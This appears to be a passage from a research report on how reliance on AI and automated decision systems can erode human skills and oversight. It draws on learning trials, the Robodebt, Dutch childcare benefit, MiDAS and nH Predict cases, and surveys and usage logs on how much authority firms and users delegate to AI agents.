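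Both studies compare pilots at one point in time. They suggest that regular practice preserves a skill, but they don't measure how long a pilot who has lost it needs to get it back. Airline pilots return to the simulator for regular checks, so even the long-haul pilots had never gone ten years without flying by hand, but an official who only approves decisions might go that long without making one.

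Bainbridge recommended much the same remedy for plant operators, who would control the plant manually for a short period in every shift or, failing that, practise on a simulator. The agency could ask each caseworker to decide a few claims a week without the software, and to practise on old files with known outcomes. But as Bainbridge also noted, nobody can simulate a fault that nobody has foreseen, so training has to teach general ways of investigating a problem as well as the answers to familiar ones.

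### Randomised studies of learning with AI

The evidence on beginners is stronger, because researchers can assign them to learn with or without AI. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Hamsa Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial in Turkish high schools. According to Knowledge at Wharton, nearly 1,000 mathematics students practised with GPT Base, which worked like an ordinary chatbot, with GPT Tutor, which drew on teachers' input and gave hints instead of answers, or with only their usual materials.

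*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) brings together the results of this and other trials. GPT Base raised practice scores by 48%, but its users scored 17% lower than the control group in an exam without AI. GPT Tutor raised practice scores by 127% and caused no detectable harm in the exam. According to PsyPost, students with GPT Base copied even its wrong answers and misjudged how much they had learned. GPT Tutor used the same model as GPT Base with different instructions, so the benefits agency could adopt a similar remedy even if nobody trained another model.

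Professionals who rely on AI can also fail to learn new skills. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers two tasks that required an unfamiliar software library (a set of ready-made code). Half could use an AI assistant, and everyone then took a quiz without AI. In the paper, the AI group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, a gap of about 15 percentage points. Anthropic, which supported the research, gives a slightly larger gap, with average scores of 50% for the AI group and 67% for the others. The AI group did not finish the tasks significantly faster. The score gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code, probably because programmers without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them.

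Quiz scores seemed to depend heavily on how programmers used the assistant. The four who let it write all the code averaged 39%. The seven who asked it only about concepts, and fixed their own errors, averaged 65%. The two who had it write the code and then questioned it until they understood the result averaged 86%. These groups are tiny, and the programmers chose their own approach, so the most curious may have learned more whichever approach they used. Shen and Tamkin also told everyone to work as fast as possible, which is realistic for office work but makes learning harder.

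A few minutes of AI help can make people perform worse once the help is gone. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran three experiments with 1,222 people. Some participants could get full answers to fraction or reading problems from an AI for most of a session of about 15 minutes, then lost access without warning. In the better controlled of the two fraction experiments, they solved 71% of the remaining problems, compared with 77% for people who never had AI. In the reading experiment, the figures were 76% and 89%, and the AI group also skipped more questions.

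Liu and colleagues' results are better evidence of reduced effort than of lost skill. Participants are unlikely to have forgotten how to add fractions in 15 minutes, and some may have lost interest when the help stopped, because their pay didn't depend on correct answers. Liu and colleagues tested people immediately and don't know whether the effect lasts for hours or days. Reduced effort also matters to oversight, since an official who is used to instant answers may give up sooner on a difficult file.

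Again, the harm was concentrated among people who asked for answers. They later solved 65% of the fraction problems, while those who asked mainly for hints solved 76%, about the same as the control group. These two groups had done equally well on a test beforehand, but participants chose how to use the AI, so this comparison doesn't prove that hints are safe.

Some trials found that AI helped people learn. Fan describes one by Contractor and Reyes in which access to an assistant raised 211 participants' unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain lasted at least a week. The gain went mainly to people who asked for explanations. In another trial, 968 people practised empathic conversation while an AI system assessed their attempts, and they improved by almost one standard deviation. But in a trial by Barcaui with 120 participants, those who had studied with an unrestricted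 chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower on a surprise test 45 days later.

Across these trials, people fairly consistently tended to learn when they attempted the task themselves and the AI explained or corrected their work, and tended not to when the AI made the attempt. But researchers could only assign people a type of software, not how much of the thinking to do themselves, and people can use a hint without much effort or think carefully about an answer they are given.

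Fan concludes that nobody can yet say whether AI is eroding skills across a whole population. Records of AI use cover millions of conversations but don't show what users can do without it, and trials that test this have at most about 1,000 participants. Data from one large online learning platform provide partial evidence. After ChatGPT's release, students spent less time on the kinds of problems it could solve. Their scores fell on supervised tests and rose on unsupervised ones. Other things changed in those years too, but the example shows how the usual measures of performance can improve while ability declines.

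### An office that stops hiring

None of these trials followed an organisation as its skilled staff left. A simple calculation can at least show how the loss would build up. Suppose an office has 100 trained caseworkers, loses 8% of them each year and hires none. After ten years, the number left is

100 × 0.92¹⁰ ≈ 43.

If training takes five years, the office can't return to full strength until at least five years after it decides to rebuild, however much it spends. By then only about 29 of the original caseworkers would remain, so it would need 71 new ones.

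The delay grows if recruits have to learn from experienced caseworkers. Suppose each caseworker can train two recruits at a time, every recruit finishes, and trained staff keep leaving at 8% a year:

| Years without hiring | Trained caseworkers left | Recruits they can train at once | Time needed to get back to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 43 | 86 | 5 years |
| 20 | 19 | 38 | 10 years |
| 30 | 8 | 16 | 15 years |

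After 20 years, the office can no longer train everyone it needs in one round. It must train 38 people, wait for them to qualify, and then have them help train the rest.

Avoiding the problem is also expensive. To stay at 100 caseworkers, the office needs eight new ones a year, which means keeping about 40 people in training. A manager whose software already decides most claims would struggle to justify that budget. Fan cites early studies in which firms that adopted AI hired fewer junior staff, although reduced hiring alone doesn't show that a firm has lost the knowledge it needs.

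The office may not need 100 caseworkers, however. If 20 could handle the appeals and audit the software, the office could stop hiring for about 19 years before it fell below that number, and it would need only about eight trainees at a time to keep a core of 20. The greater danger is that headcount may overstate the skill that remains, because 43 people who have spent ten years approving recommendations may not have the skill of 43 caseworkers.

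Even an office with nobody left would have ways to recover. It could rehire retired staff, borrow caseworkers from another city, or recruit from the charities and law firms that help claimants. It could also start again from the written rules, as the programme's founders presumably did. Recovery would be slow and early decisions might be poor, but the loss would be permanent only if all these routes failed. The calculation therefore supports the weak claim about oversight much more than the strong claim about permanent disempowerment.

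### Skills that oversight needs

People have given up many skills to machines without much harm. Few caseworkers can do long division in their heads as quickly as a clerk could a century ago, but claimants are no worse off, because calculators almost never make mistakes and anyone can check one against another. In a letter with the same title as the Polish study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that some of what looks like deskilling is "skill reallocation". A doctor who spends less effort on spotting growths may spend more on examining the whole bowel or deciding what to do next. They think this becomes unsafe only when hospitals fail to preserve the skills people need when the AI is absent or misleading. In a reply printed with the letter, the Polish researchers called their own study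 "hypothesis-generating".

It is hard to decide which abilities people need to keep in order to supervise AI. Shen and Tamkin suggest that programmers who do so can forget exact commands, which they can look up, but must be able to read code, find errors and understand why a program works. Similarly, a caseworker could forget the layout of a form but would still need to know which facts decide a claim and what a claimant is likely to have left out, in order to spot a well-written refusal that is wrong.

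A skill may also matter because others are built on it. Liu and colleagues note that a calculator can handle fractions, but a student who never understands them will struggle with algebra. Similarly, calculating a household's income may teach recruits that wages vary from week to week, that a lodger's rent counts in some cases and not others, and that payslips can be misleading, even if it looks like clerical work that the agency can safely hand over. The agency could automate the calculation for experienced staff and keep it in the training of new recruits.

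How quickly people need the skill matters too. If the software fails and claims can wait, staff may have time to relearn a procedure from the manual, but when tenants face eviction within days, the agency needs people who can already do the work. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend periods of "AI-off practice" and separate records of how well staff perform with and without AI. The separate records matter most here, because good results with the software may be due entirely to the software.

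### How a plateau changes the value of human skill

If AI kept improving, people might never need some of the skills they lost. An agency could reasonably stop teaching its staff to catch an error that next year's system was unlikely to make. During a plateau, that skill would stay useful for as long as the agency used the software. It would also be easier to teach, because trainers could reuse the same examples for years, updating them only as rules and claimants changed.

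Institutions would also have more time to notice a decline, but they could still miss it. Managers at the benefits agency would see files closed on schedule and few complaints from reviewers, and both could continue long after most reviewers had lost the ability to decide a claim themselves. To detect the loss, the agency would have to switch off the software for a sample of files and have someone grade the results while it still employed people who knew the right answers.

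## Case reports of automated decisions in governments and firms

During the 2010s, authorities in Australia, the Netherlands and the US state of Michigan used automated systems to find people who had supposedly been overpaid or committed fraud. In each place the authorities wrongly pursued tens of thousands of people or more, and it took years of complaints, lawsuits and press reports to stop them. None of the systems needed the AI of 2026, and the largest scheme relied on little more than division. The cases are useful evidence about a plateau in AI progress because oversight failed for several years even though the technology was not improving.

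### From front-line officials to system designers

Bovens and Zouridis (2002), in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, explained how computers change who holds discretion in agencies that make large numbers of routine decisions. Discretion is the freedom to choose how a rule applies to a particular case. In a "street-level bureaucracy", caseworkers who deal with the public have a lot of discretion. In a "screen-level bureaucracy", they enter facts into a program that shapes or makes most of the decisions. In a "system-level bureaucracy", software handles routine cases from beginning to end, and the people who turn the law into code hold the discretion.

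Decisions about Dutch student grants shifted from officials to computers long before language models existed. Officials once judged each student's needs personally, and sometimes arbitrarily. They sometimes gave women less money on the grounds that women could sew their own clothes. One head of department saw a student arrive by car and decided that anyone with a car could pay for their own education. The ministry began to mechanise the work in the mid-1960s. By the early 1980s, officials were still formally responsible for each decision, but in practice they pressed a button to accept what the computer proposed. After 1986, the remaining staff mostly typed in forms, and a person assessed an application only if the student objected.

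The designers of such a system make choices that used to belong to caseworkers, such as how to define a vague term. The student grant software contained an interpretation of the rules on travel expenses that a Dutch administrative court later rejected. A caseworker who misread the rules would have harmed only their own students, but the software applied its designers' reading to everyone. Bovens and Zouridis also warned of "digital rigidity". A Dutch prosecutor could once reduce a speeding fine if the driver proved that a road sign was missing, but after 1990 a system of cameras and fixed fines did not allow this.

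Bovens and Zouridis also saw large benefits in automation. A decision made by software doesn't depend on whether a student arrives by car, and they cited research in which the legal quality of decisions rose sharply when expert systems fully supported them. Most of the errors in that research occurred when the software gave only partial support and officials relied on it too heavily. Bovens and Zouridis therefore suggested that the screen-level bureaucracy, which keeps a person in the loop, may be the worst of the three for the rule of law. Later experiments on automation bias give some support to this.

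Even simple software can become hard to explain. *Automated Discretion* (Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens, 2020) describes the Dutch systems for child benefit and income tax, which apply fixed formulas to data from other organisations. Staff had extended the programs for years, and even IT experts could not separate the decision rules from the rest of the administrative process. Ministers and senior managers still had formal authority over changes, but they would have struggled to find out exactly which rules the systems applied.

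### Robodebt in Australia

The Australian government created the Robodebt scheme to recover welfare payments from people who had under-reported their wages. Benefits depended on a person's income each fortnight, but the tax office's figures covered longer periods, often a whole year. The scheme spread the tax office's figure evenly over the fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported.

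This works only for people with steady wages. Suppose a woman earns $1,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, loses her job, and claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights of the year. She correctly reports that she earned nothing while on benefits. The calculation gives her

$13,000 / 26 = $500 a fortnight,

so she appears to have hidden $500 in each of 13 fortnights, or $6,500 in total. If her benefit fell by 50 cents for each dollar she earned, the government would demand $3,250 that she did not owe.

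Before demanding the money, the system sent her a letter asking her to confirm or correct her income. If she could not provide enough evidence, such as payslips from several years earlier, the system treated the average as her real income and issued the debt. A Senate committee observed that the department had largely outsourced income checks to the recipients, according to the Parliament of Australia's *Data matching*. A royal commission later found that the online phase of the scheme involved "no meaningful human intervention in the calculation and notification of debts", according to AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023).

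Internal government advice warned officials in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging might not comply with social security law. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that Mark Withnell, a manager in the department that ran the scheme, dealt with this by intentionally misleading officials in the department responsible for welfare policy. He told them the scheme would not use averaging.

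A cabinet committee approved the proposal in March 2015, together with 50 others from the same portfolio. For six to eight weeks before each budget, the committee's members met constantly, for four to six hours at a time. They worked from summaries and usually paid little attention to the full proposals. The commission thought that ministers with so much business had to trust their departments. Software didn't cause this, but the ministers were in much the same position as an official who approves a long queue of recommendations. They had full authority to refuse, but they had little time and only someone else's summary to rely on.

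By Christmas 2016 the government was sending out more than 20,000 notices a week, according to LSJ's *Crude, cruel and unlawful*. Public criticism led the department to pause the scheme in January 2017, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, examined it. In April he concluded that it complied with the law, and the department resumed it. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Serena Wilson, a senior official in the policy department, had intentionally misled him. But his office also made a mistake. In a later paper, his staff called the debts accurate given the tax data the department had when it made each decision, but those data could not show what a person had earned in a particular fortnight.

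By the end of May 2017, a tribunal that hears appeals against government decisions had already rejected income averaging in about 29 cases, according to Murphy (2021) in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)*, the Federal Court judgment that approved a settlement with the scheme's victims. The government neither changed the scheme nor appealed to a court that could have settled the question for everyone. It stopped the practice only after its Solicitor-General advised in September 2019 that parts of the averaging process were unlawful. In November it conceded a test case, more than four years after the scheme began.

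According to Murphy, the government had unlawfully demanded at least $1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, or roughly $4,000 each. About 381,000 of them had paid a total of $751 million. The government promised to refund the money and agreed to pay another $112 million, including legal costs. Many people told the court about hardship and anxiety, and some about thoughts of suicide. One mother said her son had killed himself after the government demanded a debt he did not owe.

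The officials' responsibility took even longer to settle. In 2026 the anti-corruption commission found that Withnell and Wilson had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, but it did not refer them to prosecutors because it did not have enough admissible evidence. It cleared the other four people it investigated, including Scott Morrison, who was the minister in 2015 and later became prime minister.

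### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority, which also pays childcare allowance, used a model to score applications by their risk of being inaccurate. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), officials had to review the high-scoring applications by hand without any information about why the scores were high. People therefore still reviewed these applications, but they could not tell whether the scores were well founded.

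The model helped decide whom the authority investigated, but most of the harm came from what officials did next. From 2012 the authority treated parents as fraudsters if they had made a mistake in their paperwork or paid too little of their share of the childcare costs (NL Times, 2020). Officials also regarded dual nationality as suspicious. They stopped the allowance without giving reasons and demanded back what they had already paid. For example, a parent who had received €10,000 but could not account for €200 of their own contribution might have to repay all of it. This all-or-nothing approach came from an interpretation of the law, not from the software, and the country's highest administrative court accepted it until October 2019.

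The authority wrongly treated an estimated 26,000 people as deliberate frauds (Bouwmeester, *System failure in the digital welfare state*, 2023). Many fell into severe debt. The government later compared its lists of victims with child protection records and identified 1,819 children of 1,168 affected parents (Government of the Netherlands, *Targeted support offered to victims of the childcare benefits scandal*, 2023). Those figures do not show how many children would have stayed at home without the scandal. The minister said only that the scandal "may have played" a role in children being placed in care.

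The authority received warnings well before it changed its approach. In 2017 the National Ombudsman criticised its treatment of more than 200 families, and one of the authority's own lawyers advised it to compensate parents. From 2018 onwards, persistent parents, their lawyers, journalists and a few members of parliament made the affair public. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee concluded in its report to the Dutch House of Representatives, *Unprecedented injustice* (2020), that the authorities had violated basic principles of the rule of law. The government resigned a few weeks later.

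The committee blamed ministers, officials, parliament and even judges (DutchNews.nl, 2020). A second inquiry also blamed politicians and journalists who had stirred up alarm about fraud (DutchNews.nl, *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives*, 2024). It found that digital services and staff cuts had left people who struggled with forms with less help, while tougher laws punished their mistakes more severely (NL Times, *Fraud witch hunt report finds Dutch gov’t was “blind to the people”*, 2024). A clerk at a counter might have corrected such mistakes before the parent submitted the form.

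Compensating the victims also led to errors. The state promised each victim at least €30,000. In June 2026 the newspaper NRC reported that officials, despite internal warnings, had paid at least 20,000 parents who were not really victims (NL Times, *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say*, 2026). If that is right, the mistaken payments came to at least €600 million. NRC's report relies on internal documents and seven people close to the compensation scheme, not on an official finding.

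### MiDAS in Michigan

Michigan's unemployment agency was under heavy financial pressure when it automated its work. The state's unemployment rate had reached 15.3% during the recession after the 2008 financial crisis, and in 2010 the agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion, according to the University of Michigan (2024). A state audit then estimated that mistakes and fraud had cost $260 million, Michigan Public (2011) reported. The agency bought the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) for $47 million, which decided whether people qualified for benefits and whether they had committed fraud.

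Michigan's MiDAS ran for nearly two years without active human oversight. The *Detroit Free Press* obtained the agency's records for an investigation carried in Government Technology as *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*. The records pointed to a data-import fault that often led the system to accuse people of fraud without all the information it needed. In lawsuits, claimants also said it sent questionnaires to online accounts they no longer checked and treated the lack of a reply as evidence of fraud. Some people faced penalties of tens of thousands of dollars.

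Between late 2013 and mid-2015, the system flagged 53,633 cases as fraud. The state later reviewed some of these cases and found that 93% of the fraud findings in them were wrong, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). At that rate, all the cases together would include almost 50,000 false accusations, but the cases the state had not reviewed may have had a different error rate. The *Free Press* put the number of people falsely accused at 20,000 or more.

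The backlog of appeals was an early sign of trouble. It peaked at more than 26,000 cases in April 2015, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016). People took time off work to attend hearings, and one advocate complained that judges then dismissed the cases. That autumn, after lawsuits and a series of reports by a local television station, the agency said its employees would start double-checking the computer system's findings. FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016) reported that auditors still found the agency needed to do more to tell people why it had accused them.

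Michigan restored a human check on fraud decisions within about two years, much sooner than Australia or the Netherlands ended their schemes, but the people affected waited nearly nine years for a settlement. Replacing the computer system proved harder than restoring the human check, and the agency kept it. In December 2023 the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency (2023), responding to another audit, wrote that its ageing system was still causing "tremendous challenges".

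### The lawsuit over UnitedHealth's nH Predict

The best-known case from a private firm rests mainly on allegations, because firms hold few public inquiries into their own decisions. UnitedHealth, a large US insurer, sells Medicare Advantage plans, which are private versions of the public health insurance for older Americans. In 2023, the families of two patients who had died sued the company over nH Predict, a program that estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. They accuse UnitedHealth of using the program's predictions to override doctors and cut off care that the plans should have covered.

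STAT, a health news outlet, reported that internal documents set a goal for clinical staff to keep patients' rehabilitation stays within 1% of the length the program projected. UnitedHealth says it uses the program only as a guide, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*. Even if the reported target is real, that description could be true, because clinicians could still formally make every decision. But they would have almost no freedom to depart from the prediction, since 1% of a 20-day stay is less than five hours. Discretion would then have moved to the people who built the program and set the target.

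The complaint also alleges that more than 90% of appealed denials are reversed, and that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. If both figures are correct, 100,000 denials would lead to about 200 appeals and 180 reversals. The other 99,800 patients might include many with equally strong cases who were too ill to appeal, or they might mostly be people who knew that their cases were weak. With so few appeals, the reversal rate does not establish what share of all denials were wrong.

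No court has decided whether the main allegations are true. A judge dismissed several claims because federal Medicare law overrides them, but allowed the claim that UnitedHealth broke its contracts (Midpage, *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc*, 2025). That claim relies on plan documents which stated that clinicians would make coverage decisions (Chipman and Graham, *AI in insurance coverage decisions*, 2026). A promise of human review could therefore be enforceable, but only for people whose contracts contain one.

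The patients' lawyers needed more than two years to get a broad order for internal documents. In March 2026 a magistrate judge granted at least part of their requests in six of seven categories, according to Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*. In August the two sides were still arguing over whether the company could add a new defence a year after the deadline, as the *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026) shows. Most of the patients are old and ill, and some have died in the time since they needed the care.

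### Features the cases share

| | Robodebt | Dutch childcare allowance | MiDAS | nH Predict (allegations) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the software did | Averaged income and issued debts | Scored applications for risk | Decided who had committed fraud | Predicted how long a patient needed care |
| What people still did | Almost nothing before the debt notice | Reviewed cases without knowing the reason for the score | Almost nothing for nearly two years | Made decisions under pressure to match the prediction |
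| Who had to correct an error | The recipient | The parent | The claimant | The patient |
| Pressure to save money | Large forecast savings | A political campaign against fraud | Debt and an audit that found large losses | Cost of care |
| Time until the practice ended | Over four years | About seven years | Nearly two years | Dispute continues |

In the three public cases, the authority assumed that a discrepancy was the citizen's fault and left that person to prove otherwise. This saved the authority a great deal of work. A caseworker who finds an odd figure in a file might spend an hour phoning an employer. If the agency sends a letter instead, that work falls to the recipient, who may have moved house or lost the payslips. Murphy emphasised how unequal the two sides were in resources and information, and many people who received Robodebt letters could not afford to pay.

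Savings targets made errors look like success. The Australian government expected Robodebt to save $1.7 billion over five years, according to the Australian Greens' *Robodebt*. Money that people paid toward debts they did not owe brought the scheme closer to its target. Michigan's agency was also under pressure to find fraud after auditors criticised it for missing too much.

Dutch officials did not know why the model had given a family a high score, and parents received no reasons. Australia's Robodebt rule was easy to explain, but the branch that designed it did not know whether it was legal. The National Anti-Corruption Commission wrote of that branch's "profound ignorance" of social security law. A transparent model would have helped the Dutch officials but made little difference in Australia, where officials lacked knowledge of the law and of how casual workers earn their living.

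Appeals were too slow for the number of decisions. If only 5% of the people who received Robodebt's 20,000 weekly notices had gone to the tribunal, it would have received 1,000 new cases a week and needed 100 members each deciding ten cases a week. The 29 early rulings against averaging, about one for every 15,000 people who received an unlawful demand, each settled one person's debt and left the calculation unchanged for everyone else. According to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*, the royal commission described the system as "extremely rigid" because its rules would stay in place until someone changed them.

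That mismatch follows from the shift that Bovens and Zouridis described. Courts and tribunals learned to control street-level officials by reviewing their decisions one at a time. When a designer makes one choice that decides 400,000 cases, the review has to cover that choice. Bovens and Zouridis proposed that parliaments examine such systems before agencies introduce them, and that agencies publish their decision rules so citizens can check them. If a tax lawyer or welfare charity had been able to read Robodebt's rule in 2015, they would probably have found the flaw within a day.

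### How much automation contributed

People chose the policies in all three public cases. Australian officials concealed the use of averaging, Dutch officials and judges insisted on full repayment for small mistakes, and Michigan's managers let a new system issue unchecked accusations. A government with the same aims could have harmed many people using paper files. The Dutch authority's harshest rule needed no computer and would have stayed in force without the risk model.

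In Australia, the Ombudsman's office found that the department had calculated debts the same way before automation, but that officials now made less effort to establish the facts and accepted poorer information before making a decision. Automation let the department apply an old shortcut to far more people, with much less checking of whether it suited them. This supports the weak claim that oversight erodes inside institutions, because the department lost a step that had protected people, even though the technology was crude.

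Lawyers questioned Robodebt in 2014, and the tribunal repeatedly ruled against it, but nobody who objected had the power to stop it. Some of those who had that power were deceived or did not ask. A larger staff, with more people to object, might therefore not have prevented the harm, because objections protect the public only if they reach someone who can act on them and has a reason to do so.

Returning decisions to the discretion of frontline officials would not solve everything either. Dutch grant officials had treated women unfairly without any software. The royal commission accepted that automation "when done well" can make decisions more consistent and accurate, according to CDOTrends' *The Robodebt Scandal*. A correct rule, applied to reliable data, would have spared some claimants from an official's prejudice. But the three public systems used inadequate rules or data, and their agencies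 had removed the people best placed to notice or weakened their role.

### How the schemes ended

All three public schemes ended, which is evidence against the strong claim that disempowerment would be permanent. In each case, people outside the agency forced the change. Claimants went to court, reporters obtained records, auditors published criticism and politicians held inquiries. A wrong decision about money is also fairly easy to undo. By June 2021 the Australian government had refunded $707.9 million of the $751 million it had collected, or about 94%. The refunds could not undo the years of distress or any deaths.

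These outsiders could check decisions without relying on the faulty software. Judges could read the statute, and recipients could compare a debt notice with their own payslips. In the Ombudsman's investigation and the early Dutch court rulings, outsiders relied too much on an agency's account. If courts, auditors and newspapers had all lost the ability to check for themselves, the schemes could have lasted much longer. Nothing like that happened in these cases, so they provide no evidence on how a society would recover from such a loss.

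Robodebt's simplicity may also have made it easier to challenge. A lawyer could explain to a judge in a few minutes why a year's wages divided by 26 can be a poor estimate of what someone earned in a particular fortnight. It would be harder to prove that a language model treats casual workers unfairly when it weighs hundreds of details in each file and words every refusal differently. Even with years to study such a model, investigators would need access to it, and the families suing UnitedHealth had to fight for years to get documents about a much simpler program.

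### Failures that nobody discovers

These cases are famous because they went badly wrong, so someone who read only about them would greatly overestimate the risk of automating a routine decision. Zouridis and colleagues report that Dutch computers decided about 90% of the 11 million tax returns that people submitted each year. In 2014, computers also decided 77% of child benefit applications. Neither system became known for a disaster like the childcare scandal.

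But published scandals also leave out the failures that nobody has discovered. In all three public cases, the authorities demanded money or accused people of fraud, which gave the victims a strong reason to fight. A person who receives €40 a month less than they are entitled to may never notice, and someone wrongly refused a benefit may assume they did not qualify. If 1% of the Dutch tax decisions were wrong, there would be about 99,000 errors a year, most of them perhaps too small for a newspaper or a lawyer to take up.

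Auditors could get a better estimate by randomly sampling automated decisions from many agencies, including those nobody has complained about, and asking people who know the rules to decide each case again.

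## Surveys, usage logs and records of how much is delegated now

Most statistics on AI adoption count the organisations that use AI, not the decisions they hand over to it. A shop that writes its adverts with a chatbot and a benefits agency whose software refuses claims would each count as one user. AI has authority over a decision if its output takes effect before a person has approved it. An organisation can use AI without taking its advice on any decision, or take its advice on every case without giving it authority. Governments and researchers have published far more about use than about authority.

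### Firms that use AI

The OECD (2026) reports that 20.2% of firms in its member countries with available data used AI in 2025, up from 14.2% in 2024 and 8.7% in 2023. Growth slowed from 63% in 2024 to 42% in 2025. These figures cover firms with at least ten employees and exclude financial services.

AI adoption varies widely by firm size, industry and country. About 52% of large firms used AI, compared with 17% of small ones. In Sweden, 88% of information and communications firms already used it, so adoption in that industry has little room left to grow. Use grew fastest in industries that started late, such as construction and hospitality. According to Digital Watch's *AI use grows among EU enterprises in 2025*, 42% of firms used AI in Denmark, but only 5.2% to 8.5% did in Romania, Poland and Bulgaria. If all firms reached the rate of large ones, adoption would more than double, and most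 of the late adopters could use products that already exist.

Between 17% and 20% of US businesses used AI from December 2025 to May 2026, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). The US figures appear to jump in late 2025, partly because the Census Bureau changed its question. It used to ask about AI in "producing goods or services", but since November 2025 it has asked about AI in "any of its business functions" (Federal Reserve, 2026). A builder who writes invoices with a chatbot might answer yes only to the new question. ISED Canada's *The SME AI adoption blueprint* gives a US rate of 9.25% for 2025, about half the rate under the new wording.

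Workers report more AI use than firms do. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares the 18% of US firms that had adopted AI by the end of 2025 with the 41% of individuals who said they used generative AI for work. Both figures can be right, because large firms adopt AI more often and some employees use chatbots that their employer never formally adopted. A benefits agency could truthfully report that it had bought no AI while its caseworkers pasted claimants' letters into a chatbot.

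Most of this use falls far short of handing over decisions. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) analysed Census Bureau survey responses from about 117,000 US businesses, roughly 10% of those asked. Among firms whose workers used generative AI, 85% used it for writing or editing and about half for finding information. Two-thirds of firms using AI said it only helped people with their tasks. Of the firms that had replaced tasks with AI, 71% had replaced only a small number.

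The most common uses therefore fit the lowest degree of delegation, in which AI drafts and a person decides. But an official who approves every refusal the software recommends could also describe the software as "helping", so these answers don't measure how much it influences the result.

### What financial firms let AI agents decide

Few surveys ask what AI may do without approval. One that does is the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), which the bank published in October with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), a financial regulator. It covers AI agents, which are systems that can take actions as well as answer questions. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 80% of the 105 firms that completed the full survey had deployed agents. Firms could report several kinds of use:

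| What agents do | Share of firms | Closest degree of delegation |
|---|---|---|
| Support a person's decision | 80% | AI drafts or AI recommends |
| Act, but need human approval for certain actions | 22% | AI recommends those actions and may take others alone |
| Carry out actions within predefined rules | 46% | AI decides with no routine review, within set limits |
| Start and carry out actions with little human involvement at the time | 2% | AI decides with no routine review |

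The 2% figure represents about two firms and suggests that broad autonomy is rare. The 46% figure may matter more for oversight, because an agent can follow a fixed rule thousands of times without anyone looking at a single case. Australia's Robodebt scheme did its damage by applying a fixed rule. The danger depends on what the rule covers. Moving a file to the right folder needs much less supervision than closing a customer's account.

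So far, firms have mostly not used agents for the most sensitive decisions. No more than 9% used them, or expected to within a year, for tasks such as executing trades, initiating payments or approving outcomes for customers. Firms were more willing to let agents write to customers. Sixteen per cent already did, and 34% either did or planned to.

Survey results depend heavily on how autonomy is defined. CIO Dive cites a June 2026 report from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, in which 62% of financial firms had deployed agents and 93% of those firms gave the agents autonomy. That is about 58% of all the firms, compared with the 2% that reported broad autonomy in the British survey. The two results could largely agree if the Alliance also counted agents as autonomous when they act within rules or need approval only for certain steps.

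It is also hard to tell whether firms have given AI more authority. Finextra's *AI adoption in UK FS sector grows but understanding lags* reports that, in the regulators' 2024 survey, firms said 2% of their AI uses made fully autonomous decisions. The 2026 figure is also 2%, but it is the share of firms rather than of uses, and it covers only agents. A firm with one autonomous system among fifty would raise the two figures by very different amounts.

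In the full 2026 survey, 94% of firms had company-wide AI policies or standards, but only about half reported ongoing monitoring or periodic reviews of their systems. Outside suppliers provided 53% of the systems that firms considered highly important, up from 35% two years earlier. A bank that buys a system from a supplier may have trouble examining it, and 34% of respondents named limited transparency as a constraint on using outside AI.

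Regulators expect delegation to go further. *The Mills Review*, published by the FCA, describes firms moving from systems that recommend actions to systems that take them. According to Banking Exchange's *Bank of England Warns AI Agents Could Need New Rules*, Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, told a conference in June 2026 that existing rules were not built for autonomous agents, and she doubted that the rules could rely on a human in the loop for everything agents do. Technology Record's *Agentic AI marks new operational phase for financial services* reports that the Bank itself has 2,000 agents across 5,800 employees and expects to have 5,000. Those figures don't show what the agents are allowed to decide.

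### How people supervise agents in practice

Surveys record what managers say they permit, while usage logs can show what people do. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic studied people working with Claude Code, its programming agent, which by default asks the user to approve each action. Users can turn this off and let the agent decide what to do, stepping in only when they see a problem.

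People gave the agent more freedom as they gained experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, and those with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns (a turn lasts from when the agent starts working to when it stops), compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that experienced users still supervise the agent but have switched from approving each step to watching for problems.

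That reading is reasonable for programmers, who can run a program and see whether it works. A benefits official has no equally quick way to check whether a refusal is correct. The interruption rate also leaves out mistakes that users missed, so it doesn't measure how well they supervise.

The logs are some direct evidence that delegation can grow without better AI. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest turns, about one in every thousand, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. The growth was steady, with no jump when Anthropic released new models. Anthropic infers that existing models could handle more autonomy than people give them. If so, users could keep giving them more for some time after models stopped improving. But the product and its users were also changing, and the longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January. A typical turn still lasted about 45 seconds.

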